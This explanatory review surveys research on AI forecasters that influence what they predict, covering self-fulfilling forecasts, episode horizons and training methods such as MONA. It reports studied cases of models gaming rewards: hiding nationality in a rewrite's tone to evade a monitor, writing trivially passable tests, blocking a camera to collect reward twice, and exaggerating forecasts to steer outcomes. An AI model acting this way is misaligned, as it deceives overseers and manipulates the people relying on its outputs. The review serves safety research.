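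A series of runs rewards influence only if later Predictors inherit something from earlier ones, and inherit more when the earlier influence succeeded. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows how this kind of inheritance can happen with supervised learning alone. The researchers gave a small language model 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains. A program discarded the failed solutions, and the researchers trained the next version on the successful ones, including those from earlier rounds. After five rounds, the number of solved puzzles almost tripled in two domains and rose fivefold in the third.

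Corrêa and colleagues proved that this is a special case of REINFORCE. Give each successful answer a reward of 1 and each failure a reward of 0. The REINFORCE gradient is then the average of

reward × ∇log(probability of the answer)

Failures drop out of the average, leaving the ordinary supervised gradient on the successes multiplied by the success rate, so the two methods push the model in the same direction. In one domain, the model solved 52 puzzles at the start, 154 after training with the filter, and only 79 after training without it. The unfiltered version did worse even though it had 4,017 training examples in the last round and the filtered one had 356. Most of the improvement came from selecting by outcome, although nobody had programmed a reward.

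The same filter would turn a series of forecasters into a slow reward loop. Suppose a firm publishes 0.75 for half its coins and 0.833 for the other half. It keeps each forecast with a probability of one minus its Brier loss, and trains the next model to reproduce the mix of forecasts it kept. On average, the firm keeps 81.25% of the forecasts at 0.75 and 81.67% of those at 0.833. The odds in favour of 0.833 therefore grow by about 0.5% per round and reach nine to one after about 430 rounds. A stricter filter would need fewer rounds.

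The Scientist AI design has two defences against this. It records an earlier forecast as an event to explain rather than an example to copy, and each new Predictor starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit the old one's parameters. The first defence depends on how well developers label their data. Corrêa and colleagues point out that people mostly share a model's answers online when they're good, and that later models train on what people share. If a future dataset presented the Predictor's successful answers as plain text to imitate, this filter would again affect training.

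Selection between runs is harder to rule out. An operator could train several successors on the same enlarged dataset with different settings, release them all and keep the one with the lowest live error. This selection would reward influence even if each run complied with the rule. The formal definition doesn't prevent this, because it applies to one run at a time. By the second run, the effects of the first deployment are part of the past, which the shuffles leave unchanged. To prevent such selection, the rule would have to cover everyone who helps decide how the next run is done, including a manager who drops one version because of poor live results.

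If the records are complete, include the forecasts that people saw, and are not used to choose between successors by their live results, the series is closer to retraining towards consistency than to reinforcement learning. It may still fail to converge, as ordinary retraining can. The records can also be skewed even when no one rewards influence. For example, a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to.

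The safety bound also applies to each run separately, so over 100 runs the chance of at least one dangerous Predictor could be up to 100 times the bound. That Predictor's effects would then enter the next dataset and so help define the posterior used to measure danger in the theorem.

### From requirements to a working system

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for a system but do not report building one. They give no finished algorithm for rewriting sources as records of who said what, and they leave the problem of approximating the posterior efficiently to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. Those conditions include two factors being small, and nobody has measured either factor.

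Work on an implementation has begun. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was evaluating each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test core components. In September, LawZero received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Neither announcement reports results from a trained Predictor, and Lu and Bengio, also in September, still refer to the Scientist AI's design requirements.

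Some tests could be run before the full system is built. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective and relabelled data to see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. The results could provide evidence about the training method, but not about the bound, which assumes a random start.

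## The view that a pure predictor can still steer

Even if nothing in training rewards influence, a forecaster may face a question with several correct answers, because each would come true if published. Honesty doesn't determine which one to publish, but the choice can decide what happens. This is the main reason to think a system trained only to predict could still select outcomes.

### A bank with three correct forecasts

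Suppose a website publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors react to it. If the published forecast is f, the bank fails with probability

r(f) = f − (f − 0.20)(f − 0.50)(f − 0.95)

The forecast is correct whenever the product is zero, so 20%, 50% and 95% are all fixed points. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the lowest and highest fixed points have the same expected score. Here they don't:

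| Published forecast | Chance of failure | Expected Brier loss | Retraining from nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | returns to 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | moves away |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | returns to 0.95 |

Each refit replaces f with r(f). A model that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.389, 0.377 and 0.365, and ends at 0.20. One that starts at 0.60 moves to 0.614, 0.630 and 0.648, and ends at 0.95. Only the starting point determines which endpoint a model reaches. The first model ends with more than three times the loss of the second, and retraining does not correct this.

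A score-maximiser that could publish only correct forecasts would forecast a 95% chance of failure wherever it started. Without that restriction, it would forecast certain failure. The bank would then fail 98% of the time, and the expected loss would be 0.02. In the coin example, checking whether the published forecast was correct would reveal the score-maximiser. Here the restricted score-maximiser would pass that check, even though it chose a 95% chance of failure over a 20% chance because failure is easier to predict.

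### Predict-O-Matic and a withdrawn argument

In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, characters argue about whether a general-purpose prediction machine whose users act on its answers would make self-fulfilling prophecies. Some readers replied that a machine trained on a fixed archive cannot improve its score by influencing events. Others had in mind a machine that forecasts live events and learns from what happens next. They suggested that its engineers might think they were doing supervised learning when the process was closer to reinforcement learning.

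An earlier forum post on predictors as agents claimed more specifically that a powerful predictor trained on live data would learn to find the forecasts that come true when published, and would output the one with the best score. In one of its examples, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks the predictor what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she does support him. According to the post, the predictor would output whichever outcome was simpler to predict.

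A commenter answered with an algorithm that doesn't behave this way. A machine has to say whether an event has more than a 30% chance of happening. If it says yes, the event happens 90% of the time, and if it says no, the event never happens. Either answer is correct once given, but "no" makes the outcome perfectly predictable, while "yes" leaves an expected Brier loss of 0.09.

The algorithm starts by outputting "yes" half the time. In a million simulated runs, the event then happens about 45% of the time. That is above 30%, so "yes" is the right answer for those data, and the algorithm moves 1% of the way towards always outputting "yes". After thousands of repetitions it outputs "yes" almost every time, even though "yes" scores worse than "no". It would have settled on "no" only if it had started by outputting "yes" less than a third of the time.

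The post's author replied that a neural network would contain its own procedure for finding fixed points, and that training would tune this procedure, like everything else in the network, to lower the loss. The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model publishes story A 70% of the time and story B 30% of the time, and whichever it publishes comes true. The records then contain A and B in the same proportions, so the model's proportions already match its data. Even if B is much easier to predict in detail, training can only improve the model's account of A's details, not make it publish B more often. A policy-gradient learner would publish B more often, because its updates depend on the score that followed each published story.

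The 70/30 split may not last. If each refit uses a limited number of records, the proportions drift at random until one story takes over, with a 70% chance that it is A. The author also expected a model's built-in preference for simple patterns to give simpler fixed points more weight.

A larger exception arises when one story comes true more reliably than the other. In another commenter's model, a forecast of B always comes true, while a forecast of A comes true 99% of the time and otherwise B happens. B is then slightly more common in the records than in the forecasts. If B starts at 30% and each new model matches the latest records, B passes 90% after 194 rounds. The loop favours forecasts that reliably fulfil themselves, even though no update credits the model for making events predictable. The reason for the withdrawal is therefore exactly right only if both stories are equally self-fulfilling.

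### Steering through the search for an answer

A predictor might also steer because of how it produces an answer. Steven Byrnes's post *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* considers systems that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data, as language models do. In his example, researchers ask such a system to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells, then feed it articles about whatever material it names. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, and articles about hematite tend to be clear. Byrnes suggests that the system might answer "hematite" because the articles that follow would be easier to predict.

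Whether this happens depends on how the software turns probabilities into an answer. Suppose the model gives pyrite a probability of 60% and hematite 40%. Given each answer, the likeliest pyrite article has a probability of 0.001 and the likeliest hematite article 0.01. A program that searches for the single likeliest complete text compares

pyrite: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006

hematite: 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004

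and answers "hematite". A program that draws each word at random from the model's probabilities answers "pyrite" 60% of the time. The model and its training are the same in both cases, so the steering comes entirely from the search. When a commenter pointed out that sampling avoids the problem, Byrnes agreed that it does for a model with consistent probabilities, but expected practical systems to rely on rougher methods of search.

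Those methods could go wrong even when a system predicts only the next word. Suppose a system rates "pyrite" as a likely answer and an article about pyrite as unlikely to be the next thing it reads, then learns that answering "pyrite" leads to the article. It should raise its estimate for the article. If it lowers its estimate for "pyrite" instead, it has chosen an answer partly for its consequences. People often make the same mistake when they reject a well-supported claim because it implies something strange.

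In Byrnes's other, more extreme example, a system completing a sentence about a new EU law outputs a plea for help that asks for a long string of zeros as input. If someone complied, the zeros would be very easy to predict. The commenter replied that gradient descent would discourage this. When a model predicts a law about potatoes and the text turns out to be about corn, the update makes "corn" more likely. A plea for help is a poor prediction of a sentence about EU law, so training makes it less likely, however predictable the later text might be. Byrnes answered that the plea could appear even if training doesn't reward it, as a side effect of searching for the context that best explains a long stretch of text.

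The commenter has the better argument about what training rewards. Byrnes's argument concerns errors that training may fail to remove, and he reports no experiment to support it. He describes his post as brainstorming and leaves open whether the language models of the time behaved this way. The post is still useful for distinguishing two ways a system could learn about its influence. Developers can stop it from learning by experience, for instance by fixing all the training data in advance. It is much harder to stop a well-informed system from working out, from general knowledge about AI, that people will read its answers and respond.

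### Publishing a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that a forecaster's influence is not itself a problem, because people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced. In Heitzig's view, the danger arises when several forecasts would be correct, because the system then needs a rule for picking one, and a capable system could learn to use that rule to steer outcomes. Heitzig therefore proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves it nothing to choose.

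Let R(C) be the probability that the bank fails after the website publishes a set C of forecasts. If C contains a single forecast f, then R(C) is r(f). If C is empty, the website has published nothing, and R(∅) is the baseline probability of failure.

An obvious requirement is that R(C) lie in C, so that the published set contains the probability it brings about. But {20%} and {95%} both meet this requirement and share no member, so the requirement doesn't single out a smallest set. The whole range from 0% to 100% also meets it, but gives depositors no information.

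Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. A depositor who sees "20% to 40%" may settle on 20% and act on that. The set must therefore contain every probability that could come about when readers act on some part of it, and no others:

C = {R(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Let F(C) denote the right-hand side. Enlarging C keeps all its existing subsets, so it never removes anything from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, therefore guarantees that there is a smallest set that F leaves unchanged, contained in every other such set. The system reports that smallest set.

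The system computes it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first step gives the baseline, the next adds the reaction to publishing the baseline, and so on. The full construction also adds the values that these steps approach without reaching. The rule depends only on which sets contain which, so it favors neither high nor low probabilities. If publication doesn't affect the event, the answer is the ordinary single forecast.

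The result is simplest if the answer must be an interval. Heitzig proves that the interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated refitting would reach from there. The proof assumes that the response to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that the response to a published range always lies within the range of responses to its individual values. If the bank's baseline is 40%, the website publishes "20% to 40%", and if it is 60%, the website publishes "60% to 95%".

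The range "20% to 40%" is less precise than a correct forecast of 20%, so it is less useful to a user deciding whether to move their savings. It also leaves out the possibility of a self-sustaining panic at 95%. Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that includes the baseline and every single-number forecast that would come true, but for this bank it gives "20% to 95%", which is too wide to be of much use.

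Without the interval requirement, answers can also be awkward to read. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed. The baseline is 40%, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The smallest set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. The even-handed version runs from 10% to 90%, and publishing that range would lead to a success rate of about 41%.

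The construction moves some of the system's discretion elsewhere but does not remove all of it. Designers still have to choose between the smallest answer and the even-handed one, though they can do so in advance and in public. The system also has to estimate the baseline, and near the unstable fixed point a tiny error can greatly change the answer. An estimate of 49% leads to "20% to 49%", and an estimate of 51% leads to "51% to 95%". If training rewarded the results of publication, it could favour errors on one side. Heitzig's design therefore grades the underlying predictions on accuracy alone and lets no gradient pass through the search for the set. Even so, the system must estimate reactions to many sets that it never publishes, and no outcome will show whether those estimates were right.

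Declining to choose also has a drawback when one answer is plainly better. In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among fixed points to explicit, audited criteria outside the Predictor, and a preference for less predicted harm would select 20%. Most depositors would presumably want that. This is still steering, but towards a goal that people have written down. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the more cautious option of using such a forecaster only where there is a single, desirable fixed point.

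### Forecasters that compete

A decision-maker can also ask for conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each available action. Because each forecast already assumes a particular action, it can't change the outcome by provoking an unforeseen reaction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that conditional forecasts create a new way to steer, and that competition between forecasters can remove it.

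In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death exceeds 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Retraining makes the forecast swing back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximises its score reports exactly 70%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

Suppose the hospital instead asks for two conditional forecasts of the risk of death. An honest forecaster reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so the hospital provides the care and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16. A dishonest forecaster reports 95% with extra care, so the hospital withholds it, and the forecaster's accurate figure of 90% has an expected loss of 0.09. The false forecast is never scored because the hospital doesn't observe the option it rejected. Othman and Sandholm proved in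 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can prevent this for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and scores each one relative to the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other forecasters

Here s is a strictly proper score, q is the true distribution of outcomes under the chosen action, and pᵢ is forecaster i's prediction for that action. The scores add up to zero. Steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome raises every forecaster's ordinary score, so none of them gains an advantage over the others.

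Scoring forecasters against each other gives each a reason to abandon a shared lie. Suppose two forecasters both claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care. Because each is scored relative to the other, both get zero. If one instead reports the true figure of 20%, the hospital provides the care, because it acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. The honest forecaster's expected loss is then 0.16 and the other's is 0.7225, so the honest forecaster's expected relative score is 0.5625.

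By the theorem, in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the action they would have chosen had they known the truth, and every forecaster is honest about that action. It is also always an equilibrium for every forecaster to be honest about all the actions. The proof uses the fact that every forecaster's expected score in equilibrium is zero. If forecasters made a bad option look better than the best one, another forecaster could report the truth about it and earn a positive score. If a forecaster made the best option look worse than it is, a rival could describe it truthfully, get it chosen and win.

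This result requires at least two forecasters that all have the same true probabilities and optimise only for their scores. When forecasts conflict, the decision-maker must also follow the stated rule and ignore the less favourable forecast for each option. The incentive to report honestly on rejected options is weak, because a moderate misreport may not lower a forecaster's score. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules only this zero-sum form can work, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

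Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately included the gradient that runs through the decision-maker's choice in training, so an ordinary model learned to steer. It became more accurate about the actions it steered towards but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off early. With models trained on the zero-sum score, both accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's gains kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training on two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the steering faster and further than cutting the gradient through the choice.

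The simulation shows that the method can work when a known decision-maker picks from a short list. The bank is a harder case because thousands of depositors react separately, and no one person chooses an action that the forecast could be conditioned on. Vague options cause a similar problem. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how good a meal would be at each restaurant without saying what they would order, so the forecaster can still influence what they order. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a very large list of detailed options with few comparisons, provided someone can write the list.

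### Whether the whole system does the steering

One reply to these arguments is that any steering comes from the combination of predictor, users and retraining, while the predictor itself only answers questions. This seems right for a retrained forecaster. As the forecast probability that the bank fails climbs from 60% to 95%, depositors' fear raises the risk, and each refit records the increase. No part of the process compares the bank failing with the bank surviving.

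A score-maximiser and a retrained model would behave differently if the low outcome were easier to predict. Suppose the fixed points were 5%, 50% and 80%. The 5% forecast would now score better than the 80% forecast, with an expected loss of 0.0475 against 0.16, so a score-maximiser would switch to 5%. A retrained model that started at 60% would still climb to 80%, despite the worse score there.

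Users can help a predictor steer without meaning to. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking a machine the same question because its answer keeps changing. Each time, the machine's data include its previous answer and people's likely response to it, until the answer reaches a fixed point and stops changing. This doesn't require the machine to have a model of itself. Two machines that receive each other's forecasts could reach a fixed point together even if neither had any information about itself.

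The reply also covers a user who asks which program to install in a robot and then installs whatever the machine suggests. The user and the machine together act on the world, even if the answer depends only on what is true. But when several answers would each become true if given, something other than truth has to select one. In some systems a single identifiable part does this, such as the search for the most likely complete text in the pyrite example, or code that compares fixed points by their scores.

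The selection could also happen inside the trained network. Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to steer events without training designed to follow the gradient through its influence. A network might learn to search over possible forecasts and choose by expected score, or behaviour learned from historical records might generalise badly once its forecasts affect events. In those cases the reply would be wrong, because the predictor itself would be doing the selecting. Neither Demski's story nor Byrnes's post shows that ordinary training produces such a network, and the withdrawn argument failed at this step.

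Even where the reply is correct, the bank's depositors are no better off, but the reply does affect what the website should change. If retraining moved the forecast to 95%, a new scoring rule would not help, because any strictly proper rule has the same three fixed points. Starting from a lower forecast would help, and so would telling depositors that 20% and 95% are both self-fulfilling forecasts. If code selected 95% because its loss was low, starting from a lower forecast would not help, and the website would have to replace the selection rule.

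## Training horizons and episode boundaries

A forecaster can improve its score by influencing the event that determines it, as with the coin. It can also make predictions that score worse now but make later data easier to predict, as a bank's model would if it drove away customers whose repayments are hard to forecast. Whether training favours such predictions depends on how far into the future it credits them for their consequences.

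### When a worse forecast pays

In the prediction test that Krueger and colleagues built, a distorted prediction adds just over 0.25 to the present loss and removes a variance of σ² from the next step's loss. A learner with discount factor γ values that saving at γσ², so the distorted prediction pays if

γσ² > 0.25

It is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.25 when σ² = 1, and above 0.83 when σ² = 0.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile if the discount factor is above ½.

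These thresholds assume that the interaction never ends. In an episode of H steps, a sacrifice on the last step gains nothing because its benefit falls outside the episode. The learners in both tests get no input that identifies the current step, so they must behave the same way throughout. If all steps count equally, constant distortion gives up 0.25H and gains (H − 1)σ², while constant cooperation gives up H/2 and gains H − 1.

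| Steps per episode | Variance σ² above which distortion pays | Net gain per episode from constant cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never pays | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 4 |

With one-step episodes, neither sacrifice pays. With two-step episodes, cooperation only breaks even.

Both tests also assume that the benefit lasts for one step, but some effects last much longer. Suppose a single distorted forecast raises the immediate loss by just over 0.25 and lowers the loss by 0.05 at every later step, because a hard-to-predict customer has left for good. The reduction at the next step is too small to outweigh the initial increase, but over six steps it adds up to 0.30. If the episode never ends and losses are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the total reduction is 0.05γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.25 once γ is above 0.83. A bank that checked only next month's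 loss would miss this incentive.

### Intuitive and incentivised episodes

Training may still apply pressure across several steps when an engineer sets the episode length to one step. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the boundary that people draw from the span over which training actually applies pressure. The essay is part of *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training could produce AI systems that perform well only in order to gain power later.

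An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its outputs. It extends only as far as those consequences affect the training updates. Training that runs from January 1 to July 1 can't respond to anything that happens later, so the incentivised episode is at most six months long and may be much shorter.

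The intuitive episode usually matches the period over which training pushes the model to optimize if the environment resets between episodes, or if actions in one episode can't affect the next. Otherwise, whether they match depends on the training algorithm. In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point of reward and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Giving would yield more discounted reward at any discount factor above 0.1. But a plain policy-gradient learner with one-day episodes learns to take the point, because on any given day taking it earns 1 more than giving.

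Carlsmith was not entirely sure of this. An agent that starts the day with 10 points from its predecessor does better than expected, so the update might strengthen whatever policy it has, including the generosity that produced the 10 points. With a plain policy gradient, the 10 points strengthen whichever action the agent takes that day, because they arrive whatever it does, and these changes cancel out over many days. They don't cancel out in Q-learning, which is why some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners kept cooperating.

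People can also draw the boundary too tightly, for example by treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an episode. A language model learns by predicting one token at a time, but Carlsmith points out that training also encourages it to do computation early in a text that helps it predict later tokens. A language-model forecaster that reasons at length before giving a probability therefore has an incentive to plan within its answer, even if nothing rewards it for planning across answers.

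A one-step episode can also last for years. Suppose a bank trains a model by trial and error on live five-year loans, with a discount factor of zero. Each forecast is a single step, but the bank scores it when the loan ends, so the score reflects all the forecast's effects on the borrower during the loan, including those of a higher interest rate. The incentivised episode is therefore five years long. The zero discount factor stops the model from getting credit for attracting more predictable applicants next year, but it can still get credit for making the current borrower more predictable.

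The incentivised episode is a property of the training objective, and the trained system may behave differently. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes, but it learns the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. Training might not correct this if the broader goal yields just as much reward within the ten minutes. Carlsmith also distinguishes training on long episodes from using short episodes to produce a model with long-term goals. A company might do the latter by rewarding actions that look good for its long-run profit.

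One reader of the essay objected that the concept is confused and rules out by definition something that may only be rare. The objection has some force. Carlsmith concedes that a long-term goal could earn more reward even within a short episode, for instance because it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for the task. We could then naturally say that training favours the long-term goal, even though no update responds to long-term consequences. For a forecaster, the concept is most useful for its narrower purpose of identifying which consequences updates can respond to.

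### What carries influence across a boundary

A forecaster benefits in training from sacrificing its score on one forecast only if that forecast affects later ones and is credited with their scores. A forecast can affect later episodes even when training doesn't credit it with the scores from those episodes.

A forecaster's effects can carry over from one episode to the next, most obviously through the state of the world. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the recommender keeps serving readers it has already changed, and restarting it would not change them back. A bank can't return its borrowers to their starting state the way an engineer can reset a simulator.

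A forecasting agent that keeps memory files can also pass on to its next session what it published, how people reacted and what it planned to do next. Two sessions that the engineer counts as separate episodes can then carry out parts of one plan.

Forecasts can also influence later models through their training data, as with the bank's repayment records or the successive datasets in the Scientist AI design. For example, later language models can train on newspaper articles that quote forecasts.

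These carriers create an incentive only if training assigns credit across time. A notebook can make tomorrow's forecast depend on today's, but training won't favour useful notes unless tomorrow's score affects the update for today's writing. Even long-range credit creates no incentive to influence the world if nothing in the world responds to the forecasts.

### AlphaBet

A forecasting system from October 2026 shows how the stated objective and the actual update can have different horizons. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast the same event on several dates before its outcome was known. On each date, the model searches a news archive limited to articles available by then, reads articles, runs calculations and reports a probability for each possible outcome. The training set had 1,028 past events from the prediction market Polymarket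 and 3,965 forecasts to make, nearly four per event.

The reward on date t is the negative Brier score of the forecast pₜ against the eventual outcome Y, minus any penalties for badly formatted output. The objective adds up the rewards for all T dates:

maximise E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

In one version of AlphaBet, the model also keeps a notebook with its current probabilities, main evidence and open questions. Each new date begins with a fresh conversation, and the model keeps only the notebook from earlier dates.

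From the objective, the episode appears to be the whole event. But for each question and date, the training program compares 16 attempts and uses

Rₜ − (average Rₜ over the 16 attempts)

to decide which to strengthen. Later rewards don't enter this expression. If a note written on the first date makes the third forecast better, the writing of that note gets no credit for it. The incentivised episode is therefore a single date, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge when they call the update a surrogate for the full objective.

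In the version without a notebook, the shorter horizon makes no difference. Each forecast starts afresh, and the events are over, so nothing the model does on one date can affect another. That version produced the best results, on events from March to May 2026:

| Version | Brier score on Forecast-Dojo | Brier score on FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
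| Trained on several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 0.545 |
| Trained on several dates, without notebook | 0.626 | 0.528 |

These scores use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Giving every possible outcome the same probability scores 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo, a set of 230 events with several forecast dates each, and 0.680 on FutureX, a set of 343 questions. The model trained with a notebook had no notebook in the FutureX test.

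Training on several dates instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made within three days of the event. Some of this gain may come from training on almost four times as many different forecasts. Either way, a developer can train a model on a whole sequence of forecasts without rewarding one forecast for the scores of others.

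Ye and colleagues suggest that the notebook failed to help because training never rewarded notes for improving later forecasts. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. On Forecast-Dojo the two versions differ by 0.004, while the 95% confidence interval for each is about 0.1 wide. Ye and colleagues leave assigning credit across dates to future work.

### Publishing forecasts between dates

Full credit across dates would be mostly benign when training on past events. Each attempt would receive the sum of its rewards from the present date onwards, so training would favour notes that help later forecasts. The model couldn't gain by influencing the articles or outcomes, because they are already fixed. The proof that AlphaBet's objective rewards accurate forecasting assumes that the forecasts affect neither the news nor the outcomes.

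If the operator published each forecast before the next date, that assumption would fail. The coin shows how much this could matter. Suppose a forecaster makes T forecasts of the same flip, and only the first, f, appears early enough to influence it. The chance of heads is then p = 0.6 + 0.2f, as in the earlier example. The later forecasts come too late to change anything, so the best later report is p itself. The expected loss over all dates is

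(f − p)² + T · p(1 − p)

The forecaster pays for an inaccurate first forecast only once, but a more lopsided coin lowers its loss on every date.

| Credit for the first forecast | Best first forecast | Resulting chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None for its influence | 0.750 | 75.0% |
| Its own score only | 0.833 | 76.7% |
| Scores on two dates | 0.929 | 78.6% |
| Scores on three dates | 1.000 | 80.0% |

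When the forecaster is credited over three dates, it does best by announcing that heads is certain, even though heads comes up only 80% of the time. Its two later forecasts would be correct, so an audit of only the final forecasts would not reveal the false first one.

Immediate reward alone already leads to the familiar exaggeration, 0.833, so full credit makes an existing incentive stronger.

This calculation applies to a learner that compares published forecasts across many events. AlphaBet instead compares 16 attempts at forecasting the same event. If the operator published only one of them, all 16 would still be scored against the same outcome. A more predictable outcome would raise all their scores, so most of the credit for influence would cancel, much as it does under Hudson's zero-sum score.

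Publication could also change the news the model reads later. A startling early forecast might lead journalists to investigate, and their articles could make the next forecast more accurate. Full credit would also reward the early forecast for that improvement, even if the forecast was exaggerated. People might welcome the extra reporting, but a misleading forecast would have prompted it.

### MONA and the price of a short horizon

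The most direct experiments on shortening the horizon concern agents rather than forecasters. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Because the agent gets no credit for rewards it collects later, its foresight comes from the overseer's approval.

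One experiment closely resembles the bank's situation. A language model first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time.

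Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the rewriting step based on the later decision, and the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The monitor detected almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

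In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Both of these experiments have only two steps. The evidence on longer horizons comes from a toy grid in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole, so an agent can earn the reward twice by first blocking the camera's view. Farquhar and colleagues found that this strategy became more likely as the horizon grew. When they added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

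A long horizon doesn't guarantee that training will find such a strategy. The researchers also ran repeated auctions between two agents, expecting them to learn through ordinary reinforcement learning to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to bidding up to their limits, which they also did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up.

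A short horizon protects against such strategies only if the approval doesn't depend on what the action leads to. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and based approval on a score of the copy's decision, and the smuggling came back. Approval based on predicted outcomes can have the same effect. If an overseer asked a prediction market how well a rewrite would work, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a human supervisor predicted consequences perfectly, rewards based on those predictions could produce the same updates as rewards based on the consequences.

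MONA's main drawback is that it can't teach strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that turned out to be brilliant but looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably have withheld approval. They also prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert, so the method can do better than imitation. In early 2025 they thought the AI systems of the time probably didn't need MONA.

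In the loan experiment, the designers had a reason to distrust the final score, but for forecasters, the outcome of an event is the best available measure of whether a forecast was good. A forecaster trained on a panel's approval could learn only what the panel can recognise. Approval is therefore better suited to training the steps around the forecast, such as choosing what to search for or what to write in a notebook, than to training the probability itself.

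MONA also leaves single-step incentives in place, including the incentive to exaggerate on the coin, which is a one-step problem. Its central theorem is that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the reward for it.

### Setting episodes, resets and delays

Someone who wants to limit a forecaster's horizon should start with the update rule and list every later score that can affect the credit for a given output. The stated objective can make the horizon look longer or shorter than it is. AlphaBet's objective sums over all dates, but each update uses only one date. A system with one-step updates can have a longer horizon if its developers choose between versions by their live results. Ye and colleagues chose between saved versions of their model using other past events, which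 adds no credit for influencing events.

A hard cut-off is safer than a low discount factor when a forecast has lasting effects. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts rewards for the next M steps and ignores later ones, whereas discounting only makes later rewards count for less. If M is more than one, rewards beyond the cut-off can still have an indirect influence, because they can shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards inside it. They also give an example in which looking two steps ahead earns −91 in total and looking one step ahead earns 91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward.

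Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately, provided the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. For a forecaster, that suggests one published forecast per step. If an agent can publish a forecast, read the reactions and publish a revision before anyone calculates its score, it can use several actions to influence people within a single step.

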